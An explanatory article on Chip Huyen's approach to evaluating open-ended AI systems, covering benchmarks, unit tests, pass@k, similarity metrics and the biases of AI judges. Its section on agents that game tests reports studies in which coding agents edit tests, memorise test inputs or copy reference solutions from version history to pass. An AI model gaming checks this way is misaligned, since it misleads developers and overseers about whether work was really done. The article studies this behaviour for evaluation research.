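# Chip Huyen on evaluating open-ended AI systems and using AI as a judge

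## Why open-ended outputs are hard to evaluate, and why Huyen sets the criteria first

In AI engineering, evaluation means measuring how well a system does the work people want from it. The older method relies on human experts. For example, fraud analysts label transactions as fraudulent or honest, a model labels the same transactions, and engineers count the matches. This method works poorly for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, such as large language models, on which companies now build many different applications. Users often give these models work that they would struggle to do or check themselves.

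Chip Huyen is an engineer and writer who helped develop Nvidia's NeMo framework and taught machine learning systems design at Stanford. Two chapters of her book *AI Engineering* (O'Reilly, January 2025), *Evaluation Methodology* and *Evaluate AI Systems*, address the problem. Her 2025 article in the magazine ACM Queue, *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, covers much of the same material. She discussed cost in October 2025 on Lenny's Podcast, in the episode *AI Engineering 101 with Chip Huyen*.

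### What makes evaluation hard

Open-ended outputs become harder to evaluate as models improve, because better outputs take longer to check. Huyen points out that most people can see when a first grader's solution to a maths problem is wrong, but few can do so at doctoral level. A reader can reject a gibberish summary of a book at a glance. If the summary is coherent, the reader may have to read the book, check the facts and follow the reasoning, which limits how many outputs a team can evaluate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation group METR, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure even as they advance.

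The traditional method also assumes that somebody can write down the right answers, which is true for close-ended tasks. In *Lecture 12* of a Stanford course, Hashimoto (2025) gives the example of sentiment classification, where there are few possible answers and a program can mark them. An open-ended task, such as summarising or writing an essay, has so many acceptable outputs that nobody can list them all. Public benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare models, have mostly avoided this problem. According to chapter 4 of the book, 75% of the tasks in lm-evaluation-harness, a tool for running benchmarks, were multiple-choice in April 2024. Huyen doubts that such tests are a good way to evaluate foundation models, because picking out a good answer is a different skill from producing one.

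Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Huyen calls a benchmark saturated for a model once the model reaches a perfect score. In her examples, SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests from 2018, after a year, and the harder MMLU-Pro largely replaced MMLU, a broad exam from 2020, in 2024. By comparison, MNIST, an older test of reading handwritten digits, took more than 20 years to saturate, according to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now lists MMLU-Pro among its legacy evaluations, along with Humanity's Last Exam, a later and harder test.

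A case from 2026 suggests that a benchmark can stop being useful well before models reach a perfect score. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real faults in software projects. In February, OpenAI stopped using it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (OpenAI, 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up roughly a sixth of the whole benchmark, so a score in the low eighties may already be close to the highest a model can legitimately get.

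*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the observed ceiling. Across 60 benchmarks, age and size were strong predictors of saturation, and keeping the test questions private had little effect. Huyen recommends private test data for a different problem, which is that models may have memorised the answers. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) attributes much of the problem of saturation to pass/fail marking. Contest scores on ALE-Bench separate the ten best agents (AI systems that act over many steps), but the agents tie when they are marked only on whether they beat the median human. Raising the pass mark only delays the tie, so Hu recommends graded credit instead.

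### Criteria before building

Huyen would use public benchmarks only to weed out weak models. Beyond that, she wants developers to work out how they will evaluate an application before they put money into building it, which she calls evaluation-driven development. The name comes from test-driven development, the practice of writing software tests before the code that has to pass them.

Huyen's reasons for setting the criteria first are largely commercial. An engineer at a used-car dealership told her about a model that estimated the value of a customer's car. A year after launch, users seemed to like it, but he had no idea whether its estimates were accurate. In chapter 4, Huyen considers such an application worse than one that never launched, because the company pays to maintain it and might pay even more to take it down.

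Huyen observes that the applications companies put into production tend to be ones whose success they can measure. Recommender systems spread because a shop can see purchases rise, though it needs a controlled comparison to rule out a sales campaign as the cause. A bank can add up the money a fraud detector saves. Coding became a common use of generative AI because a computer can run and test the generated code. On the podcast she added booking and sales chatbots, whose conversion rate a company can compare with that of its human staff. She bases this observation on her own work with companies and gives no figures.

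She also raises the main objection to this approach. Companies that build only what they can measure may dismiss applications that would have mattered a great deal, like someone who looks for a lost key under the lamppost because the light is there. She thinks reliable ways of evaluating open-ended work would open up many new applications. That is a good reason to develop such methods, but it offers little help today to a team with a promising idea and no metric.

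### The pipeline in chapter 4

Evaluation begins with a list of criteria, which Huyen sorts into four groups. For an application that summarises legal contracts, domain-specific capability is how well the model understands contracts. Generation capability covers whether the summary is coherent and faithful to the source, and instruction following covers whether it keeps to the requested length and format. Cost and latency are the price of a summary and how long it takes to produce. It can be hard to tell which group a failure belongs to. A model that fails to write a *lục bát*, a Vietnamese verse form, may lack knowledge of the form or may have misunderstood the request.

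Each criterion then needs a written guideline, with a scoring scale and an example of what earns each score. Huyen considers this the most important step, because the hard part is often deciding what "good" means. LinkedIn's developers found that a reply such as "You are a terrible fit" from their job-assessment tool could be correct but still bad, because candidates need to know what they lack and how to make it up. Huyen also wants scores translated into business terms. In her example, a support chatbot whose answers are factually consistent 80% of the time might let a company automate 30% of requests, while 98% consistency might let it automate 90%.

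Developers should test each component of a system as well as the whole. Huyen describes an application that finds a person's current employer in a PDF résumé by first extracting the text and then searching it for the employer. If the final answer is wrong, the developer can't tell from that alone which step failed. So the developer tests the first step by comparing the extracted text with the true text, and the second by measuring how often it finds the right employer when given correct text.

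Averages can hide differences between groups, so Huyen advises developers to look separately at groups such as paying users, free users, and inputs with typing errors. In an example she borrows from medicine, model A beats model B in both groups of cases, by 93% to 87% and by 73% to 69%, but loses overall, by 78% to 83%, because most of B's cases came from the easier group.

The size of the test set depends on the difference a team wants to detect. Huyen passes on a rough guide from OpenAI for 95% confidence that one system is better than another:

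| Difference in score | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 10 |
| 10% | about 100 |
| 3% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | about 10,000 |

These values fit the formula *n* ≈ 0.96/*d*², where *d* is the difference written as a fraction. The formula comes from the standard margin of error for a single pass rate near 50% (1.96² × 0.25 ≈ 0.96). Two systems tested on separate sets would need about twice as many examples each as the guide suggests. To check whether an existing set of 100 examples is large enough, a developer can repeatedly draw 100 examples from it at random with replacement and score the system on each draw. If one draw gives 90% and another 70%, the result is not trustworthy.

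In Huyen's fullest example of an open-ended task, which comes from the podcast, a user asks a "deep research" tool to study Lenny's Podcast and report which topics interest its host, which videos could get the most views and what he is missing. Huyen checks each step the tool takes to produce the report, rather than having a hundred experts write prompts and mark the reports, which is slow and extremely costly. The tool first writes search queries, perhaps five. If they all combine the podcast's name with a different month, they add little, but queries that combine the name with data labelling or frontier labs can find new material. She then checks how much the search results overlap, whether they have both breadth and depth, and whether they are relevant to the user's request. The tool may search again to fill a gap before it writes the summary, which also has to be checked.

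Anthropic's advice in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* seems to conflict with this. Anthropic says it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. The two positions are compatible if evaluators use checks on the steps to locate faults and base the score on the finished report. For research agents, Anthropic suggests checking whether the retrieved sources support the claims, whether the report covers the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative.

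### When evaluation does not pay

All this takes work, and on the podcast Huyen concedes that skipping it can be a sound decision. She imagines an executive whose application works well enough and whose customers seem happy. An engineer proposes a proper evaluation, which would occupy two people and might raise performance from 80% to 82% or 85%. The same two people could launch a new feature and gain far more. Huyen does not take this approach herself, but she has seen it work in enough companies to respect it as a decision about return on investment.

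The sample sizes needed to measure small gains strengthen the executive's case. At a pass rate of 80%, a team needs about 1,500 examples to detect a two-point gain, so it would have to pay for the test set as well as the improvement. But an executive who weighs 80% against 85% already has some measurement, so the realistic choice in Huyen's example is between a rough evaluation and a thorough one. The car dealership had no measurement and could not have made that comparison.

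Huyen does not make the concession for applications that run at large scale, applications whose failures could be catastrophic, or products whose quality is the company's competitive advantage. For these, she wants a strict view of what can go wrong before anything reaches users.

Even a small test set can reveal that a prompt change has made a system worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tried several prompt changes on two small open models, with 30 test cases for each of three tasks. One task required answers with citations from supplied documents. After generic rules were added to the user prompt, one model's passes on that task fell from 26 of 30 to 9, a drop too large to be noise. The experiment is stronger evidence for testing every change than for setting the criteria before building a first version.

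### Criteria that people find only by grading

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, generally advise against eval-driven development in their FAQ, *AI Evals*. They argue that ordinary software fails in predictable ways, while a language model can fail in endlessly many, so evaluators written in advance test for errors that developers have imagined rather than observed. They recommend that a team gather about 100 records of use and annotate at least the first 30 by hand, noting anything that looks wrong. The team then groups the notes into types of failure, counts how often each occurs, and builds evaluators for the types that justify the effort. Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning competitors.

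Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen, in which a language model proposes criteria, the user edits them, and the model writes several candidate checks for each. The user meanwhile marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. The nine industry practitioners who tried it needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back and changed earlier grades. The researchers called this "criteria drift" and concluded that people cannot completely determine the criteria before judging outputs.

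Nine people working on one task is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that domain experts and lay users also refined their criteria and added new ones after seeing outputs. But some of their earlier concerns faded during the review, perhaps because the concrete outputs narrowed their attention, and the new criteria may partly reflect those particular outputs. If so, a list written beforehand preserves concerns that people would otherwise forget after seeing the first batch, a benefit that Husain and Shankar underrate.

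The disagreement is partly about wording, since Husain and Shankar object to writing evaluators before features, whereas Huyen asks for criteria. In chapter 4, she tells developers to find these criteria by trying out test queries and judging several responses to each, and she expects the criteria to evolve. They do disagree about how stable an evaluation process should be. Huyen warns that a process that changes constantly cannot guide development. Husain and Shankar accept that scores from different dates may not be comparable, and would track long-term progress through product measures such as revenue or the rate at which customers leave.

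Anthropic recommends eval-driven development, in which engineers write tests for capabilities that the agent does not yet have, then improve it until it performs well. It does so partly because two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about edge cases, and writing the tests resolves the ambiguity early. But its practical advice is closer to Husain and Shankar's. It suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which requires a system that has already failed, and it acknowledges that teams get surprisingly far at first with manual testing and intuition. Its own coding agent, Claude Code, began with feedback from employees and outside users, and the evaluations came later. Anthropic says so few tasks are enough early on because each change tends to have a large effect. By the estimate in OpenAI's guide, 50 examples are enough only when effects are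 that large, since they can reveal a difference of about 14 points but not a much smaller one.

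## Checking whether the task was done, and comparing outputs with reference answers

Chapter 3 of *AI Engineering* calls two evaluation methods exact because neither depends on anyone's opinion of the output. The first checks functional correctness, meaning whether the output does what the task requires. The second measures how similar the output is to a reference answer prepared beforehand. Huyen considers functional correctness the most reliable measure of an AI system and advises developers to use it wherever a task allows.

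### Running the code

Code is the standard case because a computer can run it. In Huyen's example, a user asks a model for a Python function, gcd(num1, num2), that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. An evaluator runs the code to see whether it is valid, then gives it 15 and 20. The function is wrong if it doesn't return 5, but one correct result isn't enough to show that it works, since a function that always returns 5 would also pass. Programmers therefore write several such checks, called unit tests, for each piece of code, and were doing so long before AI could write code.

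*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark that applies the same idea to 164 hand-written problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. Huyen reproduces one that asks for a function to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Two of its seven tests use the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2, in which the closest numbers, 3.9 and 4.0, are 0.1 apart. The function should return True for a threshold of 0.3 and False for a threshold of 0.05.

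A careless program might compare only neighbouring numbers in the list. It would pass five of the seven tests and fail the two in which the close numbers are not neighbours, such as 5.9 and 5.0 in the list 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0. Without those two tests, the benchmark would count the program as correct.

### Scoring several attempts

A model can write different code each time it gets the same problem, so HumanEval allows it several attempts. Huyen defines the score, pass@k, as the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. If a model solves five of ten problems with *k* = 3, its pass@3 is 50%.

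Chen and colleagues found that this simple calculation varies a lot from run to run. They instead generated a larger number of samples, *n*, for each problem (200 in their experiments), counted the number *c* that passed, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all problems. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*, and C(*n*−*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* samples drawn at random contain no correct solution.

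If 3 of 10 samples pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, and pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. Treating 0.30 as the model's true success rate and calculating pass@3 as 1 − 0.7³ gives about 0.66. On average, this second method underestimates pass@3 because it allows the same failed sample to be drawn more than once.

A model with a high pass@k can still give a user a wrong answer, because somebody has to pick the right attempt. When Chen and colleagues gave one of their models 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% of the problems at least once. When they picked the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, without using the tests, that attempt was correct for 44.5% of the problems. Pass@1 is the more relevant figure for a product that shows users a single answer.

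### Where the method stops, and Huyen's forecast

Functional correctness also works outside programming. A Tetris bot can be judged by its score, and a system that schedules computing work to save energy can be judged by the energy it saves. Many tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no measurable objective, but a program can still check parts of the output. In their FAQ on hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar recommend simple code checks for any failure that an objective rule can identify, such as a tool call with the wrong arguments.

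Huyen adds that functional correctness is limited when AI can do only part of a task, because evaluators then have to judge that part, which can be harder than judging the final outcome. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game, for example, but it takes a strong player to say how good a single move was. She therefore expects more applications to rely on functional correctness as AI systems learn to complete longer tasks from start to finish.

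AI systems have learned to complete longer tasks. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert cites measurements by METR showing that the length of task the best models complete half the time doubles roughly every seven months. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of their days, contributors produced work that AI models estimated would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Whether evaluators can rely on functional correctness for such work depends on the quality of the tests.

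### Tests that accept wrong code or reject right code

HumanEval had too few tests. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many, almost every model's score fell, by up to 28.9% for pass@100. The researchers also had to correct some of the benchmark's reference solutions.

The SWE-bench tests have the same weakness. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a bug in how seaborn, a Python charting package, handled missing values in either of two inputs. The test covered only the case where both inputs had missing values, so an incorrect fix passed. According to the paper, such gaps inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified by an estimated 2.3%.

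Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly and found much more inflation. In *SWE-ABS*, they wrote plausible but incorrect repairs to find out what the tests missed. Their stronger tests rejected about one in five of the repairs that had previously passed. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The lower score is not necessarily correct, since new tests can be too strict or too lenient.

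Overly strict tests were the more common problem in the audit that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. OpenAI's recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. Some tests required details that the instructions left out, and others let incomplete repairs pass. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

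Even a sound test suite measures only part of what developers want. A project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test if it is badly written, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover.

### Agents that game the tests

An agent can also pass tests without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written instructions and told models to follow the instructions. A model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. Leading models cheated often on tasks from real software projects and much less on short programming puzzles. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

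More capable models do not always cheat more. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, confirmed cheating rose over several generations of models until it affected most of the tasks compared, then fell sharply in the newest ones. Agents often found the reference solution in the project's version history. The comparison is rough because the models did not all run under the same conditions. Blocking one way to get a solution sometimes left others available, so the researchers ran agents again after each repair and checked the new passes.

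*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of Huyen's forecast. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering results separately, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. The written specification required these combinations to work, so a complete program should have passed both sets of tests.

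The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, and the gap widened with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on those above 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, while some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

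Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent optimised its test score at the expense of the real goal. That label is probably too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that just memorised the test inputs, but when a program's parts fail to work together, the failure may be unintentional, and weaker models had larger gaps. Either way, the visible tests overstated how well the software worked, most severely on large programs.

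This evidence supports only part of Huyen's forecast. Longer tasks give evaluators a finished product to test, but a larger product can fail in more ways, and its features can interact in more ways than a test suite can cover. A chess game is easy to score because its rules define every possible result. Most software has no such rules, so longer tasks also require better tests, some of them hidden from the agent.

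### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs allow a more complete check than software tests do. A mathematician or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which then checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. Unit tests try a program on a handful of inputs, whereas a checked proof covers every case to which the theorem applies.

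Checking whether the task was done helps with the problem in the title of Huyen's article, evaluating work that exceeds the evaluator's abilities. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. After years of work, the referees were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not verify all the computer calculations. Hales and his collaborators then wrote a formal version, and proof assistants finished checking it in 2014.

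People still have to confirm that the formal theorem means what they intended. If it doesn't, even a flawless proof establishes the wrong result, much as a program can pass tests that do not match its instructions. But a theorem and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so they take much less work to check.

### Comparing an output with a reference answer

When nobody can run or formally check an output, an evaluator can compare it with a reference answer. The simplest comparison is exact match, which accepts an output only if it is identical to the reference. It suits short answers, such as 13 for "What's 10+3?", but is sensitive to format. Lambert notes that a formatting mismatch can reduce a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. A grader that searches for the phrase "The answer is:" may miss a correct number that the model put in a box.

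Lexical similarity gives partial credit for shared wording. It usually counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Manning's *The dawn of automatic evaluation* traces the approach to BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for translations in 2002, and ROUGE, which Lin introduced for summaries in 2004. BLEU is based on the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. The basic form of ROUGE measures the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the output.

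Shared wording can be a misleading sign of correctness. Suppose the reference answer is "The train to Leeds leaves at noon". The wrong answer "The train to Leeds leaves at nine" shares six of its seven words with the reference, and five of its six pairs of consecutive words. The correct answer "It departs for Leeds at midday" shares only two of its six words and none of its pairs. Both BLEU and ROUGE would therefore score the wrong answer higher. More reference answers would help, but for an open-ended task nobody can list every acceptable wording.

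Chen and colleagues found the same problem in code. They calculated BLEU scores for their model's HumanEval programs and plotted them for four randomly chosen problems. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher. They concluded that a better BLEU score may not mean that more programs work. Some developers still use such measures for a narrower purpose. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which trains models to write code, uses CodeBLEU to check whether training is stable. CodeBLEU is a variant of BLEU that also compares the structure of programs. The paper uses pass@1 as its main measure and never selects a model by CodeBLEU.

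Semantic similarity tries to compare meaning instead of wording. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the evaluator calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *A* and *B*:

cos(*A*, *B*) = (*A* · *B*) / (‖*A*‖ ‖*B*‖).

The numerator multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A good embedding model should place "noon" and "midday" close together because they mean the same thing, but it may also place the sentences about the noon and nine o'clock trains close together because both are about a departure to Leeds. The score depends on which texts the model places close together, so a single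 wrong detail may barely change it.

Husain and Shankar now advise against using similarity measures to evaluate outputs in most AI applications. They give the example of an estate agent's assistant that offers unavailable viewings. A similarity score will not catch the mistake, but a simple check against the list of available viewings will. They still find similarity useful for finding documents related to a search query and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is. An AI judge can also compare an output with a reference answer, and its instructions can specify which differences matter.

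Chapter 3 also covers perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word or symbol in a text. Huyen explains in her 2019 article for The Gradient, *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling*, that a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Low perplexity shows that the model predicts a text well, but a popular misconception may be easier to predict than a correct answer.

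## AI as a judge: how it works, its biases and its limits

An AI judge is an AI model that evaluates the outputs of AI models. It can grade answers that no program can check and that have no single correct wording. Huyen considers using AI judges one of the most common ways to evaluate AI systems in production, possibly the most common. She cites LangChain, a maker of tools for building AI applications, which reported that AI judges did 58% of the evaluations on its platform in 2023.

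### What a judge receives and returns

In the simplest use, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a score, for example from 1 to 5. It can also receive a reference answer and return "true" if the two answers mean the same thing. Or it can receive a question and two answers and return the better one. Developers use these choices to train and rank models.

Most of Huyen's figures on AI judges come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the same three uses. Comparing pairs requires many more judgments as the number of models grows, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Scoring answers one at a time requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

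A reference answer helps most when the judge might be misled by the answers it is grading. On ten maths questions, each judged twice with the answers in a different order, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, although it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. Telling it to work out its own answer before grading reduced the failures to 6. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3.

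### Writing the prompt

The prompt is part of the judge, so the same model with a different prompt may give different scores. According to chapter 3 of the book, the prompt should state the task, explain the criterion in detail and define the scoring system. Judges do better with categories, such as "relevant" and "irrelevant", than with numbers. If a team needs numbers, a short scale such as 1 to 5 works better than a wide one or a continuous score between 0 and 1. The prompt should include scored examples, as should the written guideline for each criterion.

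A more detailed prompt does not always produce a better judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges on 400 comparisons that people had already made. Adding a list of five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5, changed agreement with people by at most about two percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58% to 65%. Combining the criteria and the reasoning, and judging each pair in both orders, raised it to 69.5%. The criteria were general ones, such as accuracy and clarity, so the experiment did not test the detailed, application-specific guidelines that Huyen recommends.

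### Why the method spread, and what its best-known figures measure

Huyen says that using AI as a judge is popular mainly because it is fast, easy and fairly cheap. A model can judge a book summary, for example, in seconds rather than hours. Developers can ask a judge about any criterion, from toxicity to factual accuracy, and it can explain its decision, which helps them audit the results. It also works without reference answers, so a team can use it on live traffic. Huyen adds that each model in a sense aggregates many people's views, so its judgments may represent theirs.

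She supports the method with two figures. The first comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, on which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The human judges were 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six models. Both percentages leave out ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted it as a tie when GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers swapped places. The 85% therefore covers only 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with one another 63% of the time.

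Agreement also rose with the difference between the models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer comparing two similar versions of an application should expect agreement near 70%.

Some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. If two raters choose between A and B, and each picks A half the time, they will agree on 50% of cases by chance. An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

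In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) studied 21 AI judges across about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers equate 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48 and attribute the whole difference to chance.

The arithmetic does not support that explanation. Even with three labels (A, B and tie) and a one-in-three chance of agreement, 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. The 85% leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while Norman's kappa appears to include them. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues reported 66% agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.49, close to Norman's figure. By this estimate, ties account for about half of the difference and chance for the other half. The same calculation gives a kappa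 of about 0.45 for agreement between people. Huyen is right that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but neither level of agreement was high.

Her second figure is a "near-perfect" correlation of 0.98 between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In AlpacaEval, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is its win rate. Huyen dates the figure to 2023, but it belongs to a corrected version that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced. The original version's correlation was 0.94.

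The original judge favoured long answers. Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model for either concise or detailed answers and compared them with its standard ones. Its win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. To correct for length, they fitted a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(model + length difference + instruction difficulty).

They then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The 0.98 is a correlation between two rankings of 38 models, so it gives little indication of how often the judge is right about a single answer, since many errors on individual answers can cancel out in a ranking.

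### Scores that vary, and judges that change

An AI judge can give the same answer different scores on different runs. Huyen suggests adding examples to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% in experiments by Zheng and colleagues. However, those experiments measured how often GPT-4 kept its verdict when two very similar answers swapped places, not how consistent it was across repeated runs. The three added examples also quadrupled the cost, and the researchers left them out of their main experiments, partly because the examples might introduce new biases.

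Norman and colleagues ran 16 AI judges repeatedly, using the setting that minimises randomness. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the judges' average reliability was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions.

A larger practical problem is that judges' scores have no standard meaning. Huyen compares three open-source tools that measure "faithfulness", how closely an answer keeps to the source material. MLflow scores it from 1 to 5, Ragas gives 0 or 1, and LlamaIndex answers YES or NO. If the same answer gets a 3, a 1 and a NO, a developer has no obvious way to decide which to trust. Converting the scores to a common scale would not solve this, because the tools also give their judges different instructions.

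Scores from a single tool can also stop being comparable over time. If an application's coherence score rises from 90% to 92% in a month, the application may have improved, or a colleague may have corrected a typo in the judge's prompt and made the judge more lenient. The risk is greater when a different team manages the judge. The judge can also change while its prompt stays the same, because providers sometimes update their models without notice. A team can check for such changes by having the current judge rescore last month's saved outputs. In the book's *Chapter Summaries*, Huyen concludes that judges are unreliable for tracking an application over time, and that teams should supplement them with exact evaluation, human evaluation or both.

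AI judges also add cost and delay. If the same model writes an answer and then judges it on three separate criteria, the application makes four calls instead of one. Huyen suggests using a cheaper judge or checking only a sample, although a sample will miss some failures. Judging each answer before showing it also makes the user wait longer.

### Position bias and self-bias

Huyen reports that AI judges often favour the first answer they see, while people tend to favour the last. In a test with very similar answers, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases and GPT-4 did so in 30%. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and declare a winner only if the verdict stays the same.

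Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. If there were no ties, 0.192 would mean that the answer in one position won about 69% of the time. Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Norman and colleagues measured 0.125. The results probably differ because Soumik used pairs of identical answers, which are easy to recognise as ties.

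Repeating the same test does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer, whatever its quality, would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the judges tested, with a reliability of 0.992, and also had the strongest position bias.

Judging in both orders can lower accuracy when one answer is clearly better. Soumik also used LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Counting conflicting verdicts as ties lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on this set from 73% to 62%, because some of the discarded verdicts had been correct.

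The evidence for self-bias is weaker than Huyen suggests. She cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists, because they had little data and the differences were small.

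Huyen explains self-bias by suggesting that whatever makes a model likely to produce an answer also leads it to score that answer highly. This is plausible, but the win rates do not test it. In Soumik's comparison of 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers, judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family. Self-bias is also hard to isolate, because a judge may prefer its own answer because it is better.

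### Has verbosity bias faded?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. Huyen guessed from this and a similar result in another study that verbosity bias might disappear as models became stronger.

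The findings of Norman and colleagues seem to support Huyen. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested. Soumik, however, tested five of the same judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in three. Soumik paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts, and measured preference as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

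| Judge | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length | Soumik: preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
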